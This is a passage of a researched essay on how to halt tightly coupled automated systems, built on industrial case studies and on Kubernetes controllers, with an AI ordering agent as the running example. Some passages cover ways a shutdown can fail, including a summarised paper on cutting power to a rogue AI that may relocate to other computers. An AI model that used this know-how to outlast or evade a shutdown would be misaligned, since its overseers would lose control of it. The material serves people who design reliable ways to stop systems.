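As with the twenty kitchens, the calculation fails if one cause, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors, affects them together. Operators face the same choice. If all eight organisations in the chilled-food chain had to agree before anyone blocked a product, they would rarely block one by mistake but would often fail to block a dangerous one.

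This kind of stop would suit an automated chain where a measurement can reveal danger, such as the temperature of a cold store or the number of orders placed in an hour. It can work even if an AI agent runs the ordinary controls, and official guidance on AI in industrial control advises against letting language models make safety decisions. But a pressure gauge would not have detected the peanut, and a safety system cannot detect that people no longer want a product the plant is making correctly.

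### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly lines have a gentler stopping procedure. A worker who notices a defect pulls the *andon* cord, which lights a sign showing where the problem is. A team leader comes to help while the line keeps moving. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the leader cancels the call and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops when the car reaches the end of the workstation, by which point workers at the other stations have also finished their tasks.

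Asking for a stop is therefore easy, and workers do it often. The stop also goes ahead unless the leader acts to prevent it. Automated approval systems could copy this by holding an order when nobody answers a query in time, whereas much business software treats silence as permission to continue.

Small stocks of part-built cars between sections of an assembly line keep a stop from spreading. Suppose the line makes one car a minute, and the buffer between two sections has room for ten cars and holds six. If the earlier section stops, the later one can work for six more minutes. If the later section stops, the earlier one can work for four minutes before it runs out of room. A full buffer would protect only the later section, and an empty one would protect only the earlier section, so a buffer that has to limit stops in both directions should be about half full.

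The buffer can also hold products with the defect that caused the stop. If a worker pulls the cord over a badly fitted brake, the six waiting cars may have the same fault, and the next section will go on fitting seats to them. The warehouse's three days of peanut meals are a much larger buffer with the same drawback. Toyota can deal with this easily because it runs both sections and a leader can walk from one to the other.

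### When the power has to stay on

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it stops. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel are radioactive and continue to give off *decay heat*. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation in 1948. If a reactor has run at full power for *T* seconds and has then been off for *t* seconds, its heat as a share of full power is about

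0.0622 × (1/⁵√*t* − 1/⁵√(*t* + *T*)),

where ⁵√ means the fifth root. For a reactor that has run for a year, *T* is about 31.6 million. One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600, and the formula gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032), or about 1%. The table applies it to a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, which is typical of a large power station, and adds the amount of water that the heat could boil away.

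| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (megawatts) | Boiling water turned to steam (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 | 48 |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 | 21 |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 | 11 |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 | 6 |

More detailed methods give a somewhat higher figure for the first hour. The heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, so waiting a day helps much less than one might expect.

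Most reactors use electric pumps to carry this heat away. A stopped reactor generates no electricity, so the pumps draw power from the grid. Because restoring a grid after a collapse can take many hours, a nuclear plant also keeps diesel generators and batteries.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the grid connection. The three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, and the diesel generators started. The stopped reactors still needed power for cooling, but about fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Without enough cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted. A single diesel generator that survived at the sixth reactor kept both that reactor and the fifth cool.

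That dependence lasts for years, although the fuel gives off less heat over time. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine lost all outside power for about a month from 23 September 2025. Its six reactors had produced no electricity since 2022, but staff had to run diesel generators continuously to cool the fuel.

Some ordinary factories also need power even when they produce nothing. An aluminium smelter passes a large electric current through pots of molten salt at about 960 °C, which separates the metal and keeps the pots hot. After roughly four or five hours without power, the contents begin to solidify. This happened to many of the pots at the Portland smelter in Australia after a power failure of several hours in December 2016, and its owners spent months restarting them. A glass furnace normally runs without a break for ten years or more, and its brick lining can crack if the furnace cools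 too fast.

Operators who want to stop making glass can stop feeding in raw material and keep the burners on. The furnace then sits hot and idle, which wastes fuel but lets them either restart it or cool it slowly. In the chilled-food chain's cold store, the robots can stop for days without harm, but the refrigeration has to continue until someone has removed the food. A plan to halt an automated chain would need to identify which equipment can stop and which must keep running before anyone cut the power. It would also need to keep the electricity supplier and the maintenance crews working.

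### Piper Alpha: a neighbour's oil

The Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea caught fire on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) reviews its findings for chemical engineers.

The disaster began when the night shift restarted a pump that had been switched off for maintenance. The platform had two pumps, one in use and one spare, that pushed liquefied gas into its oil export pipeline. Workers had switched off pump A, removed its pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a plate. That evening pump B failed. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* points out that without either pump, Piper and two neighbouring platforms would have had to shut down. The night shift decided to start pump A.

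The night shift on Piper knew that pump A was off but not that its valve was missing. The permit for the valve work was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade instead of by location, and no lock prevented anyone from reopening the pump's supply. Gas leaking around the plate fitted in the valve's place most likely caused the explosion at about 10 p.m. Many industries now require each maintenance worker to fit a personal padlock to a machine's isolation switch, so that nobody can restart it until every worker has removed their own. Piper's crew had the authority to start the pump but did not know why it was off. A halted ordering agent should also carry the reason for its halt, in a form the next shift cannot miss.

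The explosion burst Piper's oil pipeline. Two nearby platforms, Texaco's Tartan and Occidental's Claymore, were sending oil to a terminal in Orkney through a line that joined Piper's. An emergency valve on Piper seems not to have closed tightly, so their oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform. It spread across the floor and burned beneath the high-pressure gas pipelines. The Tartan gas line burst at about 10.20 p.m. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10.40 and Claymore at about 11.00.

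Each platform's manager could have stopped its oil at any time. But the explosion had cut communications with Piper, and the procedures linking the three platforms relied on those communications. According to Human Factors 101, the crews could see the fire but did not feel entitled to stop production without instructions from shore. The inquiry called the two managers "ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform" connected to their own. It concluded that joint exercises would have prevented much of the delay.

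Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil earlier would probably have made a difference, but that shutting down the gas faster almost certainly would not have, because crews on the neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the pressurised gas lines in time. They believe Piper could not be saved once the first of those lines had burst, so the crews had about twenty minutes to act, without any word from Piper.

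The British government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Each installation's operator must now submit a safety case, a detailed argument that it has identified and controlled the major hazards.

Automated companies would face the same decision whenever they lost contact with a partner. If Tartan had had a rule to stop exporting oil after five minutes without contact, it would have stopped at about 10.05. But the rule would also have shut down the platform every time a radio link failed, and spread each failure to the next company. Requiring a second sign of trouble as well, such as a sudden fall in pipeline pressure, would cause fewer needless stops.

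### Line 6B: restarting a burst pipeline

Enbridge ran Line 6B, its crude oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened there hour by hour in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

On 25 July 2010, an operator shut down the oil pipeline for a planned ten-hour pause. At 5.58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown, the pipe burst in a wetland near the town of Marshall. Several alarms appeared at once, followed within minutes by a leak alarm that compares the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it. But pressures also fluctuate during an ordinary shutdown, and the leak alarm soon cleared because it depended on flow, which had stopped. An analyst attributed the alarms to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not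 completely full. The shift lead who took over that evening later said that no one had mentioned the alarm.

The next shift restarted the line at 4.04 a.m. A company rule required staff to shut down a pipeline if they could not close such a bubble within ten minutes, but the shift kept pumping for about an hour, partly because a colleague had a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe. By then the operator was pumping in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the far terminal had received 71,062 gallons since the restart. He told the terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". The shift lead had him shut the line down.

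An on-call supervisor then said they could treat the alarms as a leak or as a bubble. The analyst called the leak alarm false, saying the software was unreliable when there was a bubble, and the supervisor told them to try again. The terminal operator objected, but they restarted the line at 7.20 a.m. and pumped for another half hour. The pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. During the two restarts they pumped out 81% of the 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) that escaped.

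Later that morning, a regional manager in Chicago approved a third attempt, reasoning that someone would have smelled a rupture and called. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 9.25 the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found nothing, and no one had told Enbridge. At 11.17 a.m. a gas company worker called the control room to report oil running into a creek. A minute later, staff closed remote valves on either side of the break.

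Control-room staff could stop the pumps at any time, and did so twice, but they could not keep the line stopped. In practice, anyone who wanted to restart it needed only a plausible reason why the alarms might be wrong. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said that staff had failed to follow their own shutdown procedures through three shifts, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*. The board recommended regularly training control-room staff as teams and using leak detection that stays accurate while a line is stopping or starting.

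Software that strictly enforced the ten-minute rule would have limited pumping during the two restarts to at most twenty minutes, instead of about an hour and a half. But software that had learned to dismiss leak alarms during column separation might have restarted the line repeatedly, with no operator at the terminal to object. Neither version would have detected the smell of oil, so an automated chain would need a way for outsiders to report harm to someone who can halt it. It would also need a rule that whoever wants to restart it must first show that the fault is gone.

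### San Bruno: ninety-five minutes to close two valves

A gas pipeline owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, California, at 6.11 p.m. on 9 September 2010. The gas caught fire, killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Gas fed the flames from both directions, and workers could isolate the break only by closing a hand-operated valve on each side of it, about a mile and a half apart. The times in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) show where the 95 minutes went:

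- **6.11 to 6.35:** Two mechanics arrived at a company yard on their own initiative, 24 minutes after the explosion.
- **6.35 to 7.06:** They stayed at the yard for 31 minutes, then decided to go and close the valves without waiting for official orders.
- **7.06 to 7.30:** They drove to the southern valve and closed it.
- **7.30 to 7.46:** They closed the northern valve.

One control-room operator said he knew within seven minutes that this pipeline had broken. Other staff were still unsure forty minutes after the explosion whether the broken line was a large transmission line or a small local one. The control room had few pressure sensors along the line and no software to locate a break. Its operators could have reduced the flow at any time by closing remote valves at a nearby station, but they did so only at 7.29, after a supervisor who had joined the mechanics asked them to.

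The company had considered faster valves before. A 2006 memorandum argued that most of the damage from a burst gas line occurs in the first thirty seconds, and that the length of the fire has little effect on safety. The NTSB disagreed because the flames acted like a blowtorch, kept firefighters away and eventually burned through buildings that could have sheltered people from a shorter fire. A PG&E manager accepted that remote-controlled valves could have saved about an hour.

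Automatic valves, which close when the pressure drops quickly, might have saved more. At a station on one side of the break, the pressure fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes, more than enough to trigger one. Pipeline companies had resisted automatic valves because of their cost and because ordinary pressure changes can close them by mistake, cutting off customers. Newer valves can be set to ignore normal fluctuations, and can alert the control room before they close so that an operator can override them.

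The NTSB had been calling for rapid-shutdown standards since 1971. After San Bruno, it asked the federal pipeline regulator to require automatic or remote-controlled valves in populated areas. Hall (2020), testifying for the board ten years after the explosion, listed that recommendation as still open. A 2022 federal rule required such valves, but only on larger pipelines that are new or replaced, so on many older lines someone still has to drive to a valve to close it.

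San Bruno is the clearest of the three cases in which more automation would have made stopping easier. The operators knew what they wanted to stop and had the authority to stop it, but locating the break and getting people to the valves caused most of the delay. In an automated supply chain, software could send a stop order to every company within seconds. That would save little time if people were still arguing about whether anything was wrong, as they were at Line 6B.

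### Accidents while stopping and starting

Stopping a plant can be dangerous even when everyone wants it stopped. The US Chemical Safety Board has investigated several accidents that happened during shutdowns and startups. In 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City kept pumping liquid into a tower whose outlet was closed. The tower overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In 2018, staff were shutting down part of a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, for maintenance when air leaked past a worn valve into equipment full of flammable vapour. The explosion punctured a tank of asphalt, which later caught fire, and thousands of people had to leave their homes.

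Keeping a unit idle has risks too. At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015, staff had put a faulty unit into a standby mode that the company called "safe park". A worn valve let flammable vapour through to an electrostatic dust filter that was still switched on, and the filter exploded.

These accidents have similar causes. Stopping or starting a process exposes its equipment to unusual temperatures and pressures, and valves that normally stay open have to seal. People also do many steps by hand that they may not have practised for years. Automation could perform those steps more consistently, but fewer people might then have ever done them.

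The board has repeated an industry estimate that accidents happen five times as often during startup as during normal operation. Suppose a plant spends 60 hours a year starting up and 8,700 running normally. If the estimate means each hour of startup is five times as dangerous, startups cause only about 3% of the plant's accidents. If it means startups cause five times as many accidents in total, each hour of startup is 725 times as dangerous. The usual wording fits either meaning, and the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to halt a plant as a precaution.

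Accident reports are much better evidence of how a halt can fail than of how often it does, because investigators study the stops that went wrong. Refineries and pipelines shut down for maintenance every year without an inquiry report, and an investigator who finds a delay in a disaster cannot say how often the same delay did no harm. To estimate how often halts fail, researchers would need the plants' own logs of every shutdown and restart, including the uneventful ones. Automated plants routinely keep such logs, but their owners seldom publish them.

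## Electric grids: disconnection, cascades and restart

Refineries, pipelines and kitchens all need electricity, so operators may be able to halt an automated plant by cutting off its supply when its own controls fail. But the grid is tightly coupled too, and suddenly disconnecting a large factory or data centre disturbs every generator on the same network within a second.

### Why a grid must balance

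The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the *frequency* of the supply. The standard is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in most of the world and 60 Hz in North America. When customers use more power than the turbines put in, the spinning machines give up some of their kinetic energy to cover the difference, and they slow down. When demand suddenly falls, the surplus speeds them up.

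How fast the frequency changes depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold. Engineers express this as an *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the system's full power. Suppose a 50 Hz system of 60 gigawatts (GW) has an inertia constant of 4 seconds and loses 3 GW of demand, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. The frequency starts to rise at

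50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 60) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second.

The machines hold 4 × 60 = 240 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and the surplus adds 3 gigawatt-seconds, or 1.25%, each second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed rises by only half that percentage, which is why the formula contains a 2. If nothing else changed, the frequency would reach 51.5 Hz in about five seconds, and many European generators may disconnect above that level to avoid damage. In practice, turbine controls start to reduce output within seconds. The same loss on a 15 GW system would raise the frequency four times as fast.

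Losing a large user also raises the voltage nearby, because less power flows through the lines. Losing a generator lowers the frequency and may raise or lower the voltage.

Operators can avoid most of this trouble by stopping large users gradually. Disconnecting 3 GW over half an hour reduces demand by 100 megawatts (MW) a minute, which power stations can follow easily. A plan to halt many data centres or factories together should therefore include a timetable and a call to the grid operator.

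### Relays, load shedding and reclosing

Grids have automatic *protection*, relays that measure current, voltage and frequency and open circuit breakers when a reading passes a limit. These relays can isolate a broken line in less than a tenth of a second. Protection helps with a deliberate halt because operators can open many of the same breakers remotely, and because it usually stops a fault from spreading. But generators and customers also have relays, set to protect their own equipment. If a halt disturbs the grid enough, those relays may disconnect equipment that nobody meant to stop.

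*Load shedding* means disconnecting some customers to preserve the supply to the rest. Control-room staff can order it, and relays do it automatically if the grid's frequency falls too low. It is the closest thing in any industry to a routine deliberate halt, with clear authority and written plans. But the switches usually control whole neighbourhood circuits, so an operator who wants to cut off a warehouse may have to cut off the clinic next door.

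Many overhead lines also return to service automatically after a fault. Lightning and falling branches often cause faults that last less than a second, so after a breaker opens, an *automatic recloser* waits briefly and closes it again. If the fault is still there, the breaker reopens. After a few attempts the recloser locks out, and the line stays off until someone restores it. Automatic reclosing hardly hinders a deliberate halt, because engineers normally set reclosers not to close a breaker that an operator has opened on purpose. Cloud software that restarts failed programs could likewise give up after a few attempts and not restart programs that an operator has stopped on purpose.

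### Texas, February 2021

The largest deliberate load shedding in US history took place during a winter storm. Two bodies investigated it: FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes reliability rules for North American grids. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs the early hours of 15 February, when power stations were freezing and demand had just set a winter record of 69,871 MW. ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid, had little time:

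- **12.15 a.m.:** ERCOT declared an emergency, which let it call on customers who had agreed to cut their use.
- **12.18 a.m.:** The frequency began to fall below its normal range.
- **1.20 a.m.:** ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW, but generators kept failing.
- **Shortly afterwards:** The frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole system. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes.
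- **7 p.m.:** Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW.

The lowest frequency was 59.3 Hz, according to Coleman, in *2021 Cold Weather*, a NERC presentation. That is only about 1% below normal.

ERCOT's halt saved the grid but endangered some of the people it cut off. Operators usually rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long, but they had to disconnect so much, for nearly three days, that rotation became difficult. They also had to use circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. Some people had no electricity for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The city of Denton, which had lost its gas supply, cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

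The load shedding ERCOT ordered also reduced the supply of gas that many Texas power stations burn, because it cut electricity to some of the wells and processing plants that provide it. ERCOT had not foreseen this, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary for Minnesota's municipal utilities. The size of the effect is unknown because the owners of many gas sites had never registered them as critical. One possible reason is that the state's application for protected status excluded "field services" until March 2021, which could have discouraged gas producers from applying.

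This loop resembles the coupled networks of power stations and computers in the mathematical models, but it was not the main cause of the crisis. FERC and NERC attributed 44% of generator failures across Texas and neighbouring regions to freezing equipment and 27% to gas supply problems of every kind. Frozen wells caused many of those problems, so load shedding can account for only part of the 27%.

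Neighbouring grid operators also had to shed load, but far less, partly because they imported up to 13,000 MW from regions further east. Texas's isolation limited its imports to little more than 1,000 MW, though it also kept problems from spreading between its grid and neighbouring ones.

The gas sites are the most useful example for an automated supply chain. A planner who protected only hospitals would have left out the gas sites that the hospitals' electricity depended on. In the chilled-food chain, the equivalent might be the company that prints the labels, because the kitchen cannot legally ship even a safe meal without them.

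### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In Texas, grid frequency reached its lowest point more than an hour and a half after ERCOT declared an emergency. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds.

Rising voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal. An expert panel reported to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, that several factors had combined to make the voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. Generators disconnect to protect themselves from high voltage, but some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The first disconnections came at 12.32 p.m. Digital Substation, a site for grid engineers, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the demand in both countries. About 60 million people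 live in the affected area.

As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and relays began to disconnect customers, but they could not prevent the collapse. Load shedding corrects a shortage of power, but it also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. The method that saved the Texas grid was poorly suited to this emergency, and operators would have had to diagnose the problem within seconds to choose a better one.

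The blackout was accidental, but it shows that operators might have as little as ninety seconds to react if a deliberate halt went wrong, which is not enough time for a phone call between two companies.

### Starting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity before they can produce any, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a complete blackout, operators therefore carry out a *black start*. The details vary between countries, but the order is broadly the same:

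1. They start the few stations that need no outside supply, typically hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators.
2. They use that power to energise a line to a larger station and start it. Nuclear plants also have a high priority, because their stopped reactors need cooling.
3. They connect customers in small blocks, so that the new generators have a steady demand to supply. This creates an *island*, a small working grid surrounded by dead lines.
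4. They build other islands in the same way, match their frequency and timing, and join them together.
5. They reconnect the remaining customers as more stations start.

Each step in restarting a grid can undo the earlier ones. On a 1 GW island with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, connecting a 50 MW town makes the frequency fall at 0.31 Hz per second, proportionally the same disturbance as connecting a 3 GW load to the full 60 GW system. The town may also draw more than its usual 50 MW at first, because its refrigerators and heaters all start at once.

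Spain could also draw power from live grids in France and Morocco. Even so, Power Peak Digest reported that some of the first black-start attempts failed and certain lines disconnected repeatedly. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 12.22 a.m. and Spain at 4 a.m., roughly 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse.

An automated supply chain could have the same problem restarting. If the ordering agent needs the cloud service, the warehouse needs orders from the agent, and the cloud company's spare parts come from the warehouse, none of the three can start first. Such a chain would need the equivalent of a black-start station, a component that people can run by hand until the others are working.

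A slow restart also makes operators less willing to stop. Suppose they think that carrying on might do as much damage as 100 hours without power, and that stopping now would prevent it. A stop that cuts power for one hour is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 1%, while a stop that cuts it for 15 hours is worthwhile only if the chance is above 15%. Operators facing the longer outage would be right to wait for stronger evidence, but it might arrive too late to be useful.

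In Texas, the same reasoning favoured stopping part of the grid. ERCOT had to choose between cutting off some customers and risking a black start in freezing weather, with tens of thousands of megawatts of generation out of action. When a system is hard to restart, operators therefore have a reason to avoid halting all of it and to halt part of it early. They can do this only if they have prepared a partial halt.

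### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and three times since 2024 a large share of them has disconnected from the grid without warning. The first event began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Reclosers at each end then tried three times to restore the line, but the fault was permanent, so nearby customers experienced six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds.

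Many of the data centres had controls that counted such dips. Typically, three within a minute made a site switch to its backup supply and stay there until staff reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand disappeared. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, and utilities disconnected none of it. Most of the demand did not return for hours.

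Two automatic systems had interacted, each working as designed. The data centres' equipment treated the grid's automatic repair attempts as signs of an unreliable supply. Perrow would have called this interactive complexity, since neither the line's owner nor the data centres could have predicted it from their own equipment. The effect on the grid was easily managed, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz and operators lowering the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

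A second event, on 17 February 2025, was about the same size. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, reported that roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power after a high-voltage line malfunctioned.

The third event, on 22 July 2026, was more than twice as large. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor on another 230-kilovolt line overheated and pulled loose, apparently because someone had not properly tightened the bolts on a connection.

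| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.56:09 | The line disconnects, recloses at once and disconnects again |
| 7.56:25 to 7.56:30 | Each end of the line tries again and fails |
| 7.56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW switch to backup power, and the voltage rises |
| 7.57:25 to 7.57:30 | The last attempts fail and the line locks out |
| 7.57:40 | Another 1,099 MW switches to backup power |
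| 8.06 | PJM's supply and demand are back within their permitted range |

The first group of data centres raised the voltage when it disconnected, which caused the second group to disconnect too, so this was a short cascade. PJM measured a net fall in demand of about 3,800 MW, and Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand in about a minute. The data centres reconnected within half an hour.

Yet the frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz. PJM belongs to a network that covers most of eastern North America, and the surplus spread across it. Within thirty seconds, PJM's exports to its neighbours grew from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW. A grid of that size could probably withstand a sudden deliberate halt of several gigawatts of data centres. There is less reason to think that a smaller or more isolated grid, such as that of Texas, could do so. The number of data centres is growing in both PJM and Texas.

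### New rules for large computing sites

NERC sent utilities recommendations in September 2025, and their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for these customers. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a highest-level alert that set out seven actions. These included studying which faults could make data centres disconnect, recording how each site behaves during a disturbance and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. Utilities had to report their progress by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions.

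On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to propose binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The draft applies to computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The first standards do not set the size of voltage dip that a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects that rule in 2027.

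These measures should make a deliberate halt easier to carry out safely, because control room staff would know how much power each site draws, how it is likely to react and whom to call. But the rules are meant to keep data centres connected, and they do nothing to stop the computers inside.

### Backup power

A data centre that loses its grid connection usually keeps running. Batteries or a flywheel instantly power the computers until diesel generators have started. In July 2026, backup systems in Virginia took over a large city's worth of electricity demand in about 90 seconds.

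*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, considers whether US authorities could stop a dangerous AI system by cutting its electricity. It lists on-site backup power as one of five reasons a shutdown order could fail, and cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper ranks cutting grid power last among the possible responses because it is the least precise and the most costly, and calls it "at best a weak backstop". It adds that cutting power is unlikely to work if the system can move to other computers faster than people can find it. It is also unclear whether anyone has the legal authority to give the order.

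Without deliveries, backup generators run out of fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW data centre would use about 25,000 litres an hour, or a full tanker lorry about every hour and a half. Sites commonly store enough for a day or two. Blocking deliveries would therefore shut down all the computers, but only after the stored fuel ran out, and it would fail if the site had its own gas-fired power station.

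The same applies on a smaller scale to the chilled-food chain. If someone cut the power to the warehouse to stop its robots, a backup generator would probably start to keep the food cold. If the robots shared a circuit with the refrigeration, they would keep picking peanut meals. Separate circuits would let the contractor stop the robots without turning off the refrigeration.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires sites of 75 MW or more that connect to the grid after that year to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during load shedding. The law exempts critical gas facilities, an exemption that might have kept more fuel flowing in 2021. In an emergency, ERCOT can also require large users with backup generators to reduce their demand or switch to those generators. Both relieve the grid equally, but a data centre that switches to its generators keeps computing.

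## Software that restarts itself: evidence from outage reports

Operators who cannot cut a data centre's power can try to stop the programs inside it. Engineers have built those programs to recover from crashes without help, and many of the recovery mechanisms also undo deliberate stops. Large software companies often publish detailed reports when recovery goes wrong. These reports apply most directly to an automated chain's ordering and scheduling software, and less directly to its lorries and ovens.

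### How Kubernetes replaces what an operator stops

Many companies run their programs with Kubernetes, free software that starts and supervises programs across a group of computers called a cluster. An operator sets how many copies of a program should be running, and a component called a *controller* repeatedly counts the running copies and adds or removes some to match. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* notes that a cluster may never reach a stable state. Controllers resemble the self-stabilising programs that can never finish.

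According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the controller replaces copies of an agent that disappear "for any reason", so it replaces a copy that a manager kills just as it would one that crashed. To stop the agent, the manager has to set the desired number of copies to zero rather than leave it blank, because Kubernetes treats a blank as one. Copies can take a long time to shut down, so the manager still has to check that they have stopped.

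A second controller may reverse even a setting of zero copies. Companies often keep their settings in a shared file in Git, a version-control system, and have a program such as Argo CD apply them to the cluster. If Argo CD's "self-heal" setting is on, which it isn't by default, Argo CD restores the file's settings whenever someone changes them on the cluster, and by default it waits five seconds before trying again (Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*). The table shows what would happen if the wholesaler used self-heal and the file specified three copies of the ordering agent.

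| What the manager does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Kills a copy | Kubernetes starts a replacement |
| Relabels a copy to set it aside for inspection | That copy keeps running, and Kubernetes starts a replacement |
| Deletes the controller but tells Kubernetes to leave its copies alone | All three copies keep running until Argo CD restores the controller, which adopts them |
| Sets the number to zero on the cluster | The copies begin to stop, but Argo CD changes the number back to three |
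| Deletes the agent's entry from the file | All three copies keep running, because by default Argo CD does not delete what is missing from the file |
| Sets the number to zero in the file | All three copies stop, and Argo CD reverses any attempt to restart them on the cluster |

Argo CD ignores missing entries to protect companies from accidental deletions. That is sensible for a company that wants its programs running, but it means that deleting the agent's entry, the most obvious way to remove the agent, leaves it in place.

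At GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, administrators needed to stop parts of the system while they made or restored backups, but when they set the number of running copies to zero, a controller kept resetting it. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* describes the fix, which made the controller leave the number at zero when an administrator had set it. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds copies when demand rises, normally does the same (Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*). The fix is simple, but the developers of each controller have to make it separately. A company that rents its AI model from a provider could also lose the agent because the provider may withdraw the model. New copies would then start but be unable to do anything useful.

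### Overload that outlasts its cause

Self-repair can also keep a system in a bad state. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which drew on problems at Facebook. A brief trigger, such as a surge in demand, overloads a system, and the system's reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has passed. The most common reaction of this kind is a retry, in which a program that gets no response sends its request again.

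The following example takes its capacity, demand and retry interval from a model in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a server can handle 35 requests a second and normally receives 30. Customers' software repeats each unanswered request every four seconds until an answer comes. The server handles all requests, including repeats, in order of arrival. Suppose demand then jumps to 100 requests a second and returns to 30.

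| Seconds since the surge began | Requests waiting after a 2-second surge | Requests waiting after a 3-second surge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 125 | 195 |
| 7 | 105 | 260 |
| 15 | 65 | 460 |
| 28 | 0 | 1,230 |

The critical backlog is 140 requests, because the server needs four seconds to clear that many. The two-second surge stays below it, so nobody repeats a request and the server's spare capacity of five requests a second clears the backlog. The three-second surge exceeds it. Soon every request arrives at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more a second and spends at least half its work on repeats. The backlog keeps growing although customers want no more than they did before.

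A deliberate pause can also start the spiral. At normal demand, switching this server off for five seconds would do so, but switching it off for just under four would not. Operators who briefly halt part of a system, or halt some of its servers and leave the rest to carry the load, could therefore cause an overload that continues after they restore everything.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to components that each behave sensibly alone. Repeating lost requests and answering every request both help the customer, but together they prevent recovery. The researchers argue that the usual response, turning customers away, treats a symptom. A server with 35 units of capacity would need only 30 to answer all new requests if it handled them before repeats. Making customers wait longer before each repeat would also work, but answers would be slower.

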